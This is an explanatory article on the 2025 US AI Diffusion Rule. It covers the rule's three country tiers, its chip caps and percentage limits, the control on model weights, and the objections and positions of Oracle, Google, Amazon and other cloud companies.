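# How AI Developers and Cloud Providers Responded to the Biden AI Diffusion Rule

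## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The AI Diffusion Rule, officially titled the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was a US regulation on the export of advanced AI chips and of the trained parameters, or weights, of the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer had its headquarters, how many chips it wanted and how well it could guard them.

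BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, under President Donald Trump, the agency announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. In the months before the announcement, Oracle, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all took positions on the rule. Much of their argument concerned a few numbers in its text.

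### Why BIS wrote it

By January 2025 BIS had controlled AI chips for a little over two years, mostly with China in mind. In October 2022 it began to require licenses for advanced chips going to China because it believed that military and intelligence services there would use AI for weapons design, battlefield decisions and surveillance. A year later it extended the controls to more countries of concern, and to buyers anywhere in the world if they or their parent companies were headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS judged that even small numbers of chips were dangerous in certain hands. The 2025 rule dealt with the rest of the world, and with numbers of chips large enough to train a leading AI model.

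One reason was diversion, the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country that may not lawfully have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that credible open-source reporting had identified Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in various uncontrolled countries. The bureau did not estimate how many chips were diverted this way.

The second reason, which would have applied even without smuggling, was to keep the most powerful models, and the chip clusters used to train them, in places where theft and misuse were unlikely. Leading developers planned to train models on clusters many times larger than any that existed, and BIS expected these models to help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons and to support powerful cyberattacks. A thief could also copy a model's weights and send them anywhere at once, which is impossible with a physical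 chip.

BIS also gave reasons to allow chip exports. Foreign companies needed large quantities of chips to get the full economic benefit of AI, and American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. Most of the rule's complexity comes from trying to meet these needs while still restricting exports.

BIS did not name the Gulf or Southeast Asia when it gave its reasons for the rule, though other explanations often cite the large data centers planned there. Its argument about where large clusters should be located applies to both regions. Reuters reported in December 2024, in a story carried as Republic World's *Google, Microsoft, Other Cloud Providers Could Get Key Role* (2024), that the plan borrowed from a national security agreement Microsoft had signed with the US government that April. The agreement allowed Microsoft to provide AI technology to G42, a company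 in the United Arab Emirates. It let chips and models go to the Gulf on condition that an American company took responsibility for their security, and the new rule made a similar arrangement into a general program.

### The three tiers

The rule's text has no "tiers". Lawyers, journalists and the companies themselves used the word for its three groups of countries.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 others: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and, in Europe, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and because, in BIS's view, their companies would use advanced AI to further common security interests. A buyer in Tier 1 could get chips without a license if it certified that it would not pass them on to companies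 from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The exception did not cover a buyer located in Tier 1 whose parent was headquartered outside it, such as the German subsidiary of a company from India, a Tier 2 country.

Tier 3 was Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing rules for them, under which it would deny any license application by default.

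All other countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), were in Tier 2. They included some close American partners, and only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later singled out Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries left out of Tier 1.

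### Four routes into a Tier 2 country

BIS counted chips by their total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. The law firm Perkins Coie estimated that 790 million TPP equals roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip, close to the rating of Nvidia's H100. The conversions below use that per-chip figure to express TPP in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

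A chip could reach a Tier 2 country in four main ways.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Did the chips count against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer not based in Tier 3 | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100-equivalents) | No |
| Ordinary license | Any buyer not based in Tier 3 | The country cap: 790 million TPP through 2027 (about 50,000) | Yes |
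| National validated end user | A company approved for one country | Per company and country: 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000), rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000) | No |
| Universal validated end user | A company based in Tier 1, approved once for many countries | Set shares of the company's own computing power | No |

The small-order exception was for universities, hospitals, ordinary businesses and anyone else with no plans to train a frontier model. The exporter had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer, and distributors could not use the exception. BIS defined the buyer as the parent company that ultimately owned the chips, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. That definition would not stop a smuggler from setting up companies with no visible connection to each other.

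Larger orders needed a license and were subject to a country cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would review applications with a presumption of approval until the chips licensed to a country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further ones. The cap was a single total for 2025 through 2027. Chips that broke, or that their owner moved or sold, no longer counted toward it. If a government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could raise its country's cap to as much as double, about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when the rule was published.

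The cap applied only to buyers without special approval, so a country could have more chips in total than the cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paper *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains the count using an imaginary company, ABC. While ABC bought under ordinary licenses, its chips counted against the host country's allocation. Once it became a national validated end user, it received its own allocation, and its chips no longer counted against the country's. Several such companies could operate in one country, each with up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. BIS wrote that it meant the caps to encourage companies to seek validated status and so take on the security conditions attached to it.

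BIS based the national allocations on its estimate of how large a cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced models in each period, and set them about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind that level. A data center company in Brazil or the United Arab Emirates could therefore grow every quarter and still remain about a generation behind the leading developers, at least with the chips it held in that one country.

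It is hard to know how freely the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have granted national status. Applicants had to name their current and potential customers and show how they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. The text is inconsistent about whether the host government also had to reach an arrangement with the United States. Under the section on applications, Washington "may" seek assurances from that government before approving a company, but the BIS guidelines attached to the rule make a government-to-government arrangement a condition of eligibility. On the stricter reading, a Tier 2 company that met every security standard would still have had to wait for its government to reach such an arrangement.

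### What a universal validated end user had to do

Universal status was designed for companies like Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. A company based in Tier 1 would apply once, and BIS was to decide on a complete application within 30 days. Once approved, the company could build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3 without a license for each shipment, provided it told BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site.

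In return, the company accepted a long list of requirements. Its data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company had to screen staff for past work for the Chinese government or military and remove any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese producers. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the main requirements on data center security, cybersecurity and personnel.

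The company also had to keep its computing power in set places. The Bureau of Industry and Security guidelines contain three limits for a company based in the United States:

- It could place no more than 50% of its total AI computing power outside the United States.
- It could place no more than 25% in all countries outside Tier 1 taken together.
- It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1.

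A universal validated end user from another Tier 1 country, such as Japan or France, would have faced the second and third limits but would not have had to keep half of its chips at home or in the United States.

An American company with 400,000 H100-equivalents, for example, would have had to keep at least 200,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 100,000 across Tier 2, with no more than 28,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four Tier 2 countries to use its whole allowance. Any other chips it placed abroad would have had to go to allies such as Japan, Germany or the United Kingdom. Those allies could have received up to 100,000 if the company used its full Tier 2 allowance, or up to 200,000 if it built nothing in Tier 2.

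Because the limits are shares, the allowance abroad grows only when the company's worldwide total grows. If the company already has 28,000 H100-equivalents in India, it can add 7,000 more there only if its worldwide total rises from 400,000 to 500,000, with at least 250,000 of that new total in the United States. For every seven chips it adds in India, it has to add 93 elsewhere. The limits would have little effect on a company that was expanding fast at home, but a company whose growth came mainly from foreign customers would reach them early.

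The 28,000 is also less than the ordinary country cap of about 50,000. A company with universal status would have to own more than 700,000 H100-equivalents to place 50,000 in one Tier 2 country. The national program allowed far more: 320,000 per company in each country in 2027. American companies could apply for that program too, and the percentage limits applied only to companies with universal status. But under the national program they would have needed a separate approval for each country and, on the stricter reading of the text, an agreement with each government.

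A company's total would have included every advanced AI chip owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, and BIS would have checked the 50% limit on 1 February and 1 August each year. Chips that an AI developer rented from a cloud company would have counted toward the cloud company's total, not the developer's. The limits would still have affected the developer by restricting what computing power its supplier could offer and where.

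### The control on model weights

Until January 2025, US export controls on AI covered chips, the memory used with them and the machines that make them. The rule added model weights. It required a license for the weights of any closed model (one whose developer does not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS chose that threshold because controlling smaller models would have achieved little, since they were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones.

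BIS would by default deny licenses for recipients based outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 could store controlled weights in any country outside Tier 3 if the facility met the security conditions. An American developer could therefore keep its best model in a Singapore data center run by an American cloud company, but could not give the weights to a Singaporean company. Customers anywhere could keep using the model through an app or a programming interface, because the rule placed no new restrictions on that kind of access.

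The rule also required validated end users to get permission from BIS before training a controlled model in a Tier 2 country or for a Tier 2 customer. They could run finished models there without permission, and could fine-tune them within a limit of 25% of the original training. The control also applied to models trained entirely abroad if the developer had used chips subject to US export rules.

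Open models were exempt from the license requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of none trained above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. A closed model also needed no license if it was less capable than the best open model, since no one would have reason to steal it. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

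### From the draft to the comment deadline

In mid-December 2024 the Taipei Times (2024) carried a report, based on two people familiar with the draft, that companies such as Google and Microsoft would become worldwide gatekeepers for access to AI chips. The same reporting, as summarized in The Decoder's *US plans new export rules for AI chips*, already described exempt allies, blocked countries and a limit on chips for each country in between. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025) shows that the trade publication Inside AI Policy made the full draft public in January, days before the official release. Accounts of the rule sometimes misdate the leak to December because the draft was dated 10 December.

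On 19 December, Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck (2024), attacked the proposal by its exact title in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*. His second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), followed on 5 January and discussed the interim final rule that BIS was about to issue.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. It could do so because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments before acting. The rule took effect on 13 January and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 15 January. Companies had 120 days from publication, until 15 May, to comply with most of it. Comments were also due on 15 May, though the rule's public docket lists the deadline as 16 May.

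The delay left the decision on whether to enforce the rule to an administration that had not written it, and gave anyone who wanted changes four months to persuade new officials. Companies used several channels. Oracle published a third post, *America Last?* (2025), on 4 February. After that month's AI summit in Paris, Microsoft appealed to the new government in the title of *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. In March companies also commented on the administration's AI Action Plan, a general strategy in which export controls were one subject among many. The government's request for comments drew more than 10,000 responses, according to *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*. Other channels included Senate testimony and letters from trade associations. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), sent on 20 March, the technology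 industry group TechNet asked the Commerce Secretary for narrower controls aimed at specific risks, but also for more resources for BIS to enforce them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) took formal comments on the rule through docket BIS-2025-0001, which listed only 67 in mid-May. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, called on BIS to "rethink" the rule in a submission dated 15 April, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

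Of the six companies, only Anthropic is known to have submitted a formal comment. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is dated 29 April, carries the rule's identification number and went to BIS through the Federal Register's website. Oracle, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI may also have submitted comments, but the count of 67 comes without names. Most evidence of their positions comes from documents written for other purposes. A company can attack a rule in a blog post without proposing replacement wording, and it may give export controls only a few paragraphs in a filing on national AI strategy, so its silence on a particular clause in these documents is weak evidence that it accepted the clause.

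## Oracle: withdraw the rule and start again

Oracle, a database company that also rents out computing power from data centers around the world, began attacking the rule before BIS published it and eventually asked the government to withdraw it. Ken Glueck made the company's case in three posts. The first two, from 19 December and 5 January, discuss the draft. He had evidently read it early, since he could already list its 20 favored countries in December, weeks before the trade press made the text public. The third, from 4 February, discusses the published rule. By then BIS had dropped Poland and Switzerland from the favored countries, leaving 18 besides the United States, and had given companies 120 days to comply instead of the 60 Glueck had expected.

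### December: quotas and "Mario's Law"

Glueck began by arguing that the United States should spread American AI infrastructure around the world as fast as possible, rather than hold back its chips to gain time. He expected countries that could not get enough American chips to buy Chinese ones.

Glueck thought BIS had misunderstood how easily countries could replace American chips with Chinese ones. AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once, and an operator can split a large job among as many of them as it can connect. Glueck called this "Mario's Law", a reference to the video games that GPUs ran long before they ran AI. He argued that a country that could not get 10,000 American chips could do the same work with 30,000 Chinese chips a third as fast, perhaps at a lower price if Beijing subsidized them. He cited as a precedent Huawei,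 the Chinese telecom equipment maker, which used cheap, subsidized networks to win a dominant share of the world market and, by his account, all of Africa's.

The arithmetic is correct, although the extra chips need extra electricity and networking. BIS capped total computing power rather than the number of chips because it worked from the same premise. But the argument also depends on Chinese companies having had tens of thousands of chips to spare for foreign customers, and Mario's Law does not show that they did. If extended, the argument would also undermine the case for the controls on China that Oracle supports, since Chinese developers could combine weak chips at home. Glueck did not extend it that far. In February he credited controls on chip manufacturing with frustrating China's attempt to become independent of Western technology, so he evidently thought governments could limit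 supply.

His harshest criticism in December was of the control on model weights. He argued that adversaries could do plenty of harm with weaker models or train their own. He cited a study by the research organization RAND, which had found that existing language models gave no meaningful advantage to people planning a large biological attack, though he conceded that later models might. He also pointed out that the control would stop applying to a model as soon as its developer published it. He was right, since the rule exempts any intentional publication of weights, according to the text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from Georgetown University's AGORA archive of AI laws.

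### January: ordinary cloud computing

Oracle made its best argument in the second post. Glueck wrote that most GPUs in commercial data centers are part of a larger service, such as fraud detection for a bank or supply chain management for a manufacturer. Hundreds of data centers, perhaps thousands, held such chips, but far too few to raise national security concerns. A rule aimed at frontier training would also cover these data centers because they use the same chips. Glueck concluded that BIS was, for the first time in history, regulating nearly all commercial cloud computing in the world.

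Glueck's "nearly all" goes too far. The rule covered chips above a performance threshold, not storage or ordinary processors, and expressly allowed cloud companies to rent out chips abroad for running finished models. But a company with universal status would have had to report the advanced chips at each facility to BIS twice a year and take responsibility for preventing prohibited uses of them. Glueck had a point here, because that is closer to regulating a service than to licensing a shipment.

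He also argued that cloud chips are hard to divert. The provider owns and operates them, so it knows where they are, and it watches them closely because they earn it money. He said most are also "on rails", his term for chips so closely tied to one system that nobody could move them to other work or combine them into a larger cluster.

Ownership works well against smuggling but less well against remote misuse, because a customer who rents a chip over the internet does not need to move it. BIS warned cloud companies that training a controlled model for a customer from outside Tier 1 created a substantial risk that the weights would go abroad without a license. As for the rails, Glueck did not explain what would stop the operator itself from reassigning a chip, and in December he had described GPUs as chips that people could assemble into clusters almost without limit. Keeping cloud chips separate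 is mainly up to the provider, so the argument depends on trusting the provider. BIS was willing to do so, but only with percentage limits and security conditions.

Oracle accepted more of BIS's purpose than its tone suggests. Glueck said the United States "must" control two activities abroad: the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and the development of frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. The second is close to BIS's reason for caring where large clusters were built. Glueck wanted the agency to regulate those activities directly by finding out which installations were very large, who controlled them and who their customers were, and to leave everyone else alone. Such sites have hundreds of thousands of GPUs and draw too much power to be hidden.

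This outlines a different rule, one that would have spared the bank and the manufacturer. Glueck did not say how large an installation would have to be for the rule to cover it, or how the government would learn who was renting chips inside a building it already knew about.

Some of his January complaints did not apply to the published text. He wrote that country-specific caps would make the small-order exception almost meaningless, but the published rule limited it only by buyer. He also asked what would happen to banks that run cloud systems in their own data centers. Under the exception, an American cloud company could own the chips and count them against the bank's allowance, provided the bank operated them. That would not have helped where Oracle ran the equipment itself. He gave no calculation for his claim that the draft would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%.

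### February: the request to withdraw

By the third post, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model it had developed on less powerful chips, according to early reports. Glueck took this as confirmation of Mario's Law, though it fits only loosely. R1 suggested that better training methods could reduce the need for advanced chips, but it did not show that Chinese suppliers could fill the world's data centers. Glueck himself called DeepSeek's work more evolutionary than revolutionary and suspected that the company had not told the whole story.

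Glueck again accepted controls on China and called the ban on chips for Tier 3 countries appropriate. He objected to the rest of the rule, which he considered a division of markets rather than an export control. His main evidence was that a company's allowance abroad depended on how many chips it had in total. By adding chips in the United States, a company could gain the right to place more in Indonesia, for example, although nothing about Indonesia had changed. Glueck argued that whether a given number of chips in a country is dangerous does not depend on how many the company has elsewhere.

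The shares make more sense as a way to keep most computing power in the United States and allied countries as the total grew, which was one of BIS's aims, than as a measure of danger, where this objection would be serious. Glueck was also wrong to write that the calculation was not tied to a specific kind of GPU, since the rule counted only chips at or above the control threshold. He was right that it ignored how the chips were used, so an American company could become eligible to export more by installing advanced chips in the United States for video games.

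Oracle asked the government to withdraw the rule entirely and issue a notice of proposed rulemaking in its place, so that companies could comment before anything took effect. Glueck wrote that no AI crisis was too urgent to wait 90 days.

In January he had complained that there was no comment period, but by February BIS (2025) was accepting comments, and companies had more than 90 days left to send them. Starting again with a proposed rule would still have helped Oracle, because a proposed rule binds nobody until the agency has considered the comments and issued a final version. An interim final rule like this one stands unless the agency changes it, even if the agency ignores every comment.

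### Could a company serve only three and a half countries?

A company with universal status could place up to 25% of its computing power in Tier 2, with no more than 7% in any one country there. Glueck divided 25 by 7 and got 3.57. He wrote that in some scenarios the limits would therefore reduce the number of countries supplied from 143 to about three and a half, and most of the world would receive no chips from American companies operating under universal status.

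The division is correct, but it gives the smallest number of countries in which a company could use its full allowance. Glueck treated it as the largest number the company could serve. Nothing obliged a company to place 7% anywhere. Take one with a million H100-equivalents, which could put 250,000 of them in Tier 2:

| How the company spreads its chips | Chips per country (H100-equivalents) | Tier 2 countries served |
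|---|---|---|
| As much as possible in each country | 70,000 in three, 40,000 in a fourth | 4 |
| Large sites in some markets, small ones in others | 40,000 in five, 1,000 in fifty | 55 |
| Evenly | About 1,750, or 0.17% of its total | 143 |

No company would choose the even split, because it puts too few chips in each country for a large data center. The middle row is closer to how a cloud business might want to operate, and it would have been legal. The 7% limit spread chips across more countries. Without it, the same company could have put all 250,000 in one country.

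Glueck's scenario could still have come about if a few countries had wanted very large sites. Once three of them had taken 7% each, only 4% would have been left for the other 140. The 25% limit would then have been the obstacle, and how much it constrained a company would have depended on the company's size. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, thought that 7% would likely amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. That implies a company with the equivalent of close to three million H100s or more.

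The calculation also covers only one company. Oracle, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would each have had a separate 25% allowance and no reason to choose the same countries. Local firms could have bought chips under the small-order exception, an ordinary license or a national approval.

Those other routes would have helped the countries more than Oracle. The percentages applied to every advanced chip that a company with universal status owned, so Oracle could not have avoided them by importing some chips under ordinary licenses. It could have chosen not to apply for the status. Under the rule, BIS was to presume approval of ordinary licenses for companies based in Tier 1, but the text is unclear about whether that presumption still applied once the host country had reached its cap.

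### Did FedRAMP High rule out data centers abroad?

Glueck wrote that no data centers abroad met FedRAMP High, the security standard that came with universal status. He said they could not meet it because one of its requirements, SA-9(5), confines data centers to the United States or places under US jurisdiction. If the rule had imported that requirement, universal status would have been worthless, since its purpose was to let companies build abroad.

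Glueck quoted the standard correctly. At the time, FedRAMP, the government program behind the standard, applied the restriction to all "High impact data, systems, or services". The rule's wording was looser. It required data centers to be "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High", but did not require FedRAMP's approval.

Other parts of the text are strong evidence against Oracle's reading. AGORA's copy shows that the rule allowed companies to store controlled model weights in Tier 2 countries if the facility met these same security conditions. BIS would have had no reason to allow this if no foreign facility could qualify. Glueck himself had described the location requirement more narrowly in January, as applying to the storage of US government data, which a commercial data center in Brazil would not normally hold. FedRAMP has since adopted much the same wording.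 Its 2026 *System and Services Acquisition (SA)* applies the restriction to "all federal customer data".

The drafting was still careless. BIS told companies to treat advanced model weights as high-impact information, the category to which SA-9(5) applied in 2025, but never said that the location requirement did not carry over. An assessor working through the standard list would have had to decide how to handle it. BIS could have settled the matter in one sentence, and it had time to do so, because its *Advanced Compute Resources* gave companies 365 days from publication to meet these conditions. Given that deadline, a count of zero in February 2025 was not evidence that companies would fail.

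Glueck added that the requirement also restricted allies because it reached into Tier 1. A company based in Tier 1 could ship chips to its own site in Germany under the exception for allies, which required a certificate but not compliance with a FedRAMP standard. But the security conditions covered a validated end user's data centers without distinguishing them by location. If Oracle had obtained universal status to build in India, it could not have been sure that its German site was exempt.

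Glueck's January objection to FedRAMP High was about cost, and it does not depend on SA-9(5). The standard requires annual audits, specific staffing and access controls. Glueck wrote that the great majority of commercial data centers, even in the United States, did not meet it and had no reason to. Oracle had been through the process, but he gave no estimate of the cost.

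## Google, Amazon and smaller cloud companies: the burden on cloud providers

Google shared Oracle's complaint that the rule burdened American cloud companies too heavily, but it did not ask for the rule to be withdrawn. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), a 12-page filing on the AI Action Plan sent to the White House on 13 March, has only two paragraphs on the subject. Google wrote that the rule might undermine the Trump administration's economic goals by imposing "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It supported the rule's national security goals but feared that the effects could be counterproductive.

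Fortune (2025) reported that Google did not like the rule at all. Google's filing is more cautious than that, and much less specific than Oracle's posts. In it, Google did not discuss the tiers, the country cap, the percentage limits or the security conditions, and offered no alternative to them. It also did not explain whether the burdens were disproportionate to the danger involved or to the burdens on foreign companies. Its warning about "undue competitive disadvantages for U.S. companies" suggests it had foreign rivals in mind.

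Google was clearer about enforcement. It asked the government to give BIS adequate resources, speed up licensing and equip the agency with AI tools for monitoring supply chains and catching smugglers. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University paper on how companies influence AI policy, lists Google among the companies that argued against stronger enforcement of chip controls. That misreads Google's filing, which criticizes the rule but asks for more capacity to enforce export controls. But by late April the administration had decided to cut BIS's budget for the year by 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily.

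Google promised a more detailed analysis of the rule by the 15 May comment deadline. The BIS docket record does not name the companies that commented, so it is unclear whether Google sent one. The government withdrew the rule two days before the deadline, so a company still drafting a comment had little reason to finish. The March filing is therefore the best evidence of Google's position, but it does not specify which provisions the company would have changed.

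### What the burdens were

Before the rule, an American cloud company could generally send chips to its own data center in India or Brazil without a license. Under the rule, a company that wanted large data centers in many Tier 2 countries would probably have chosen universal status and accepted its security conditions and percentage limits.

Guards, intrusion detection and annual outside assessments would have cost a cloud company money at each site. The requirement to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site could have delayed an expansion by six months. The percentage limits could have reduced sales, because a company that had already placed 7% of its computing power in one country would have had to turn away new customers there or serve them from somewhere else. Google's filing gave no figures for any of these effects, so readers can't use it to check whether the burden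 was disproportionate.

FedRAMP High, the security standard for universal status, comes from a program that cloud companies already disliked for other reasons. In a passage about selling to the US government, Google asked for faster FedRAMP authorizations. Cloudflare's *AI Action Plan* (2025), a filing by the internet infrastructure company, made a similar request and called the program "slow, costly, and burdensome". Neither company connected this to chip exports. Their complaints apply only partly to the rule, which used the program's security standard but not its approval process.

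Cloud companies would also have had to monitor their customers. Before the rule, a Chinese developer that could not import advanced chips could rent them over the internet from an American provider. The National Law Review calls this a loophole that BIS tried to close with its control on model weights. The rule presumed that certain cloud services would lead to an unlicensed export of the weights, which in effect stopped providers from offering those services to Chinese companies. To comply, a provider would have had to find out where a customer's parent company was based and whether the customer was training a model above the threshold.

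This duty was heavier than checking the buyer of a shipment, because a customer can start a new training run at any time during a contract, and it fell mainly on cloud companies. But a cloud company has at least some chance of noticing a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a chip maker can't see how its chips are used after selling them. The government had few other companies to ask if it wanted to stop Chinese developers from training large models on American chips abroad.

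The control on weights was also the part of export policy that mattered most to Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. In a filing quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta argued that export controls on open models would allow Chinese companies like DeepSeek to set the standard on which the world builds. The rule already exempted open models, so Meta was trying to keep a later rule from removing that exemption. Cloudflare, which runs open models for its customers, also asked the government to permit their free transfer around the world. Neither Platformer nor PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports Meta's view, if it had one, on the tiers or the caps on chips.

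### Small sites in many countries

Cloudflare's filing makes a more developed argument about cloud computing than Google's does, though it does not name the AI Diffusion Rule. The company uses equipment in more than 335 cities in over 125 countries to screen internet traffic for security threats and store copies of web content close to the people who use it. It also rents out computing power for inference, which means running a finished AI model rather than training one.

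Cloudflare argued that the government should treat training and inference differently. Training a powerful model takes a great deal of computing power in one place, while inference can run on a few chips near each group of users. A company with only those few chips cannot feasibly train a dangerous model. Cloudflare therefore wanted American companies to be able to offer inference abroad with minimal restrictions. Otherwise, it argued, foreign competitors would fill the gap, including companies from hostile countries.

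The rule went some way toward this, since it was stricter about training than about running finished models. But its chip limits applied regardless of how the chips were used or how far apart they were. A company with 7% of its computing power in Indonesia had reached its limit there whether it had one large cluster or a hundred small sites.

Cloudflare had a better case than Oracle on this point because it could point to physical distance, while Glueck relied on trust in the provider. Chips spread across a hundred cities are hard to combine for training, because chips in a training cluster have to exchange data constantly and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. An inspector could also verify how many chips are at a site more easily than what the provider uses them for.

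But the argument works only while each site stays small. Cloudflare accepted that developers can use the same chips for large models and for military applications, and it wrote of "limited" deployments without saying how many chips that meant. If a successful inference business grew into a very large cluster in one city, the owner could use that cluster for training.

The company asked for license exemptions that would let American companies export hardware for their own research and development, up to a threshold of total processing power, but it likewise did not suggest a threshold. The rule already had an exemption of roughly this kind, the small-order exception. A company that divided its yearly allowance of about 1,700 H100-equivalents equally among 100 Tier 2 countries would have had about 17 for each. That might have been enough to start a small inference service, but not to keep up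 with fast-growing demand. Chips below the control threshold would not have counted toward the allowance, so a provider could have made it last longer by using them for simple tasks.

Universal status would have removed the annual limit of 1,700 but imposed the security conditions, which suit a few large data centers. Round-the-clock guards are a minor expense at a site with 20,000 advanced chips, but at a site with 20 they could cost more than the equipment is worth. This example illustrates Google's word "disproportionate" better than anything in its filing. BIS could have dealt with this by exempting small sites from the physical security conditions, at least where they held no controlled model weights.

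### How American providers might have lost customers

In a television interview on 27 February, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he shared the concern that the rule limited "natural allies of the US", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025). He argued that those countries would need more chips, and that if American companies did not supply them, other countries would take over the business and the relationships.

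Jassy's remarks in Bloomberg do not cover the security conditions or the percentage limits. PYMNTS lists "cloud and chip access" among the subjects of Amazon's filing on the AI Action Plan, but the phrase could refer to exports or to domestic supply. Dinesh quotes the filing on state laws and on testing AI models, but does not include Amazon among the companies that objected to export controls. Amazon's only known objection to the rule is therefore to the limits on friendly countries, which does not show that the company accepted everything else.

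CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs to AI developers and other businesses, expressed a similar worry when the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 8 May about how the United States could remain the leader in AI. The company submitted a written statement (CoreWeave, 2025), and its chief executive, Michael Intrator, warned that poorly crafted restrictions could "inadvertently bolster foreign competitors", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders Urge Congress for ‘Light-Touch’ AI Regulations*.

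None of these companies explained how it would lose a customer, but suppose a software company in Indonesia wants computing power nearby so that its product responds quickly. Its American provider has already reached the limit of 7% of its total computing power there, or needs six months before it can open a new site, or charges more to pay for the security conditions. The customer goes to a non-American provider that has capacity. Once it has built its product on that provider's systems, moving back is expensive, so the American company may lose its later business too.

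The argument is weakest in assuming that the foreign provider would have capacity. Foreign companies also bought American chips, and the rule limited those purchases. An Indonesian provider that wanted tens of thousands of them would have faced either the country cap or the conditions of national status. The rule would have given a clear advantage only to a foreign provider that could do without American chips, which in practice meant getting enough Chinese ones.

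### Did the rule favor large American cloud companies?

Defenders of the rule can also argue that it gave American cloud companies an advantage over foreign ones. Only companies based in Tier 1 could get universal status, and the largest cloud companies in that group were American. Glueck, who wanted the rule gone, conceded that universal status would give the big American cloud companies faster access to foreign markets, but objected to its conditions. The advantage was also consistent with the rule's purpose. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule was meant to keep computing power under American regulatory oversight wherever companies deployed it.

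The size of the advantage depended on the rival. The table compares cloud companies that might have competed for customers in India, a Tier 2 country, in 2027.

| Cloud company | Route | Most it could have in India (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| American, with 1 million worldwide | Universal status | 70,000 |
| American, with 50,000 worldwide | Universal status | 3,500 |
| Japanese, with 1 million worldwide | Universal status | 70,000 |
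| Indian, with national approval | National status | About 320,000 |
| Indian, without special approval | Ordinary license | Part of a shared cap of about 50,000 |

The large American company would have had a large advantage over an Indian company without special approval. Its chips would not have counted against India's cap, so it could have kept building after BIS stopped issuing ordinary licenses. But it would generally have been able to place fewer chips in India than an Indian company with national approval. To match that company's allowance of 320,000 H100-equivalents under the 7% limit, it would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide. It could have applied for national approval itself, but then it would have had the same allowance as its Indian rival.

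The main benefits of universal status were speed and reach. If BIS had insisted on an arrangement between governments before granting national status, an American company could have signed up customers in India while its Indian rival waited. That head start would have been valuable in a fast-growing market, but it would have shrunk as governments reached such arrangements.

The rule favored large companies more consistently than it favored American ones. A Japanese company could have placed as much computing power in Tier 2 countries as an American company of the same size, and would not have had to keep half of its chips at home, as the American company would. A small American company would have had to meet the same security conditions as Google for a much smaller allowance.

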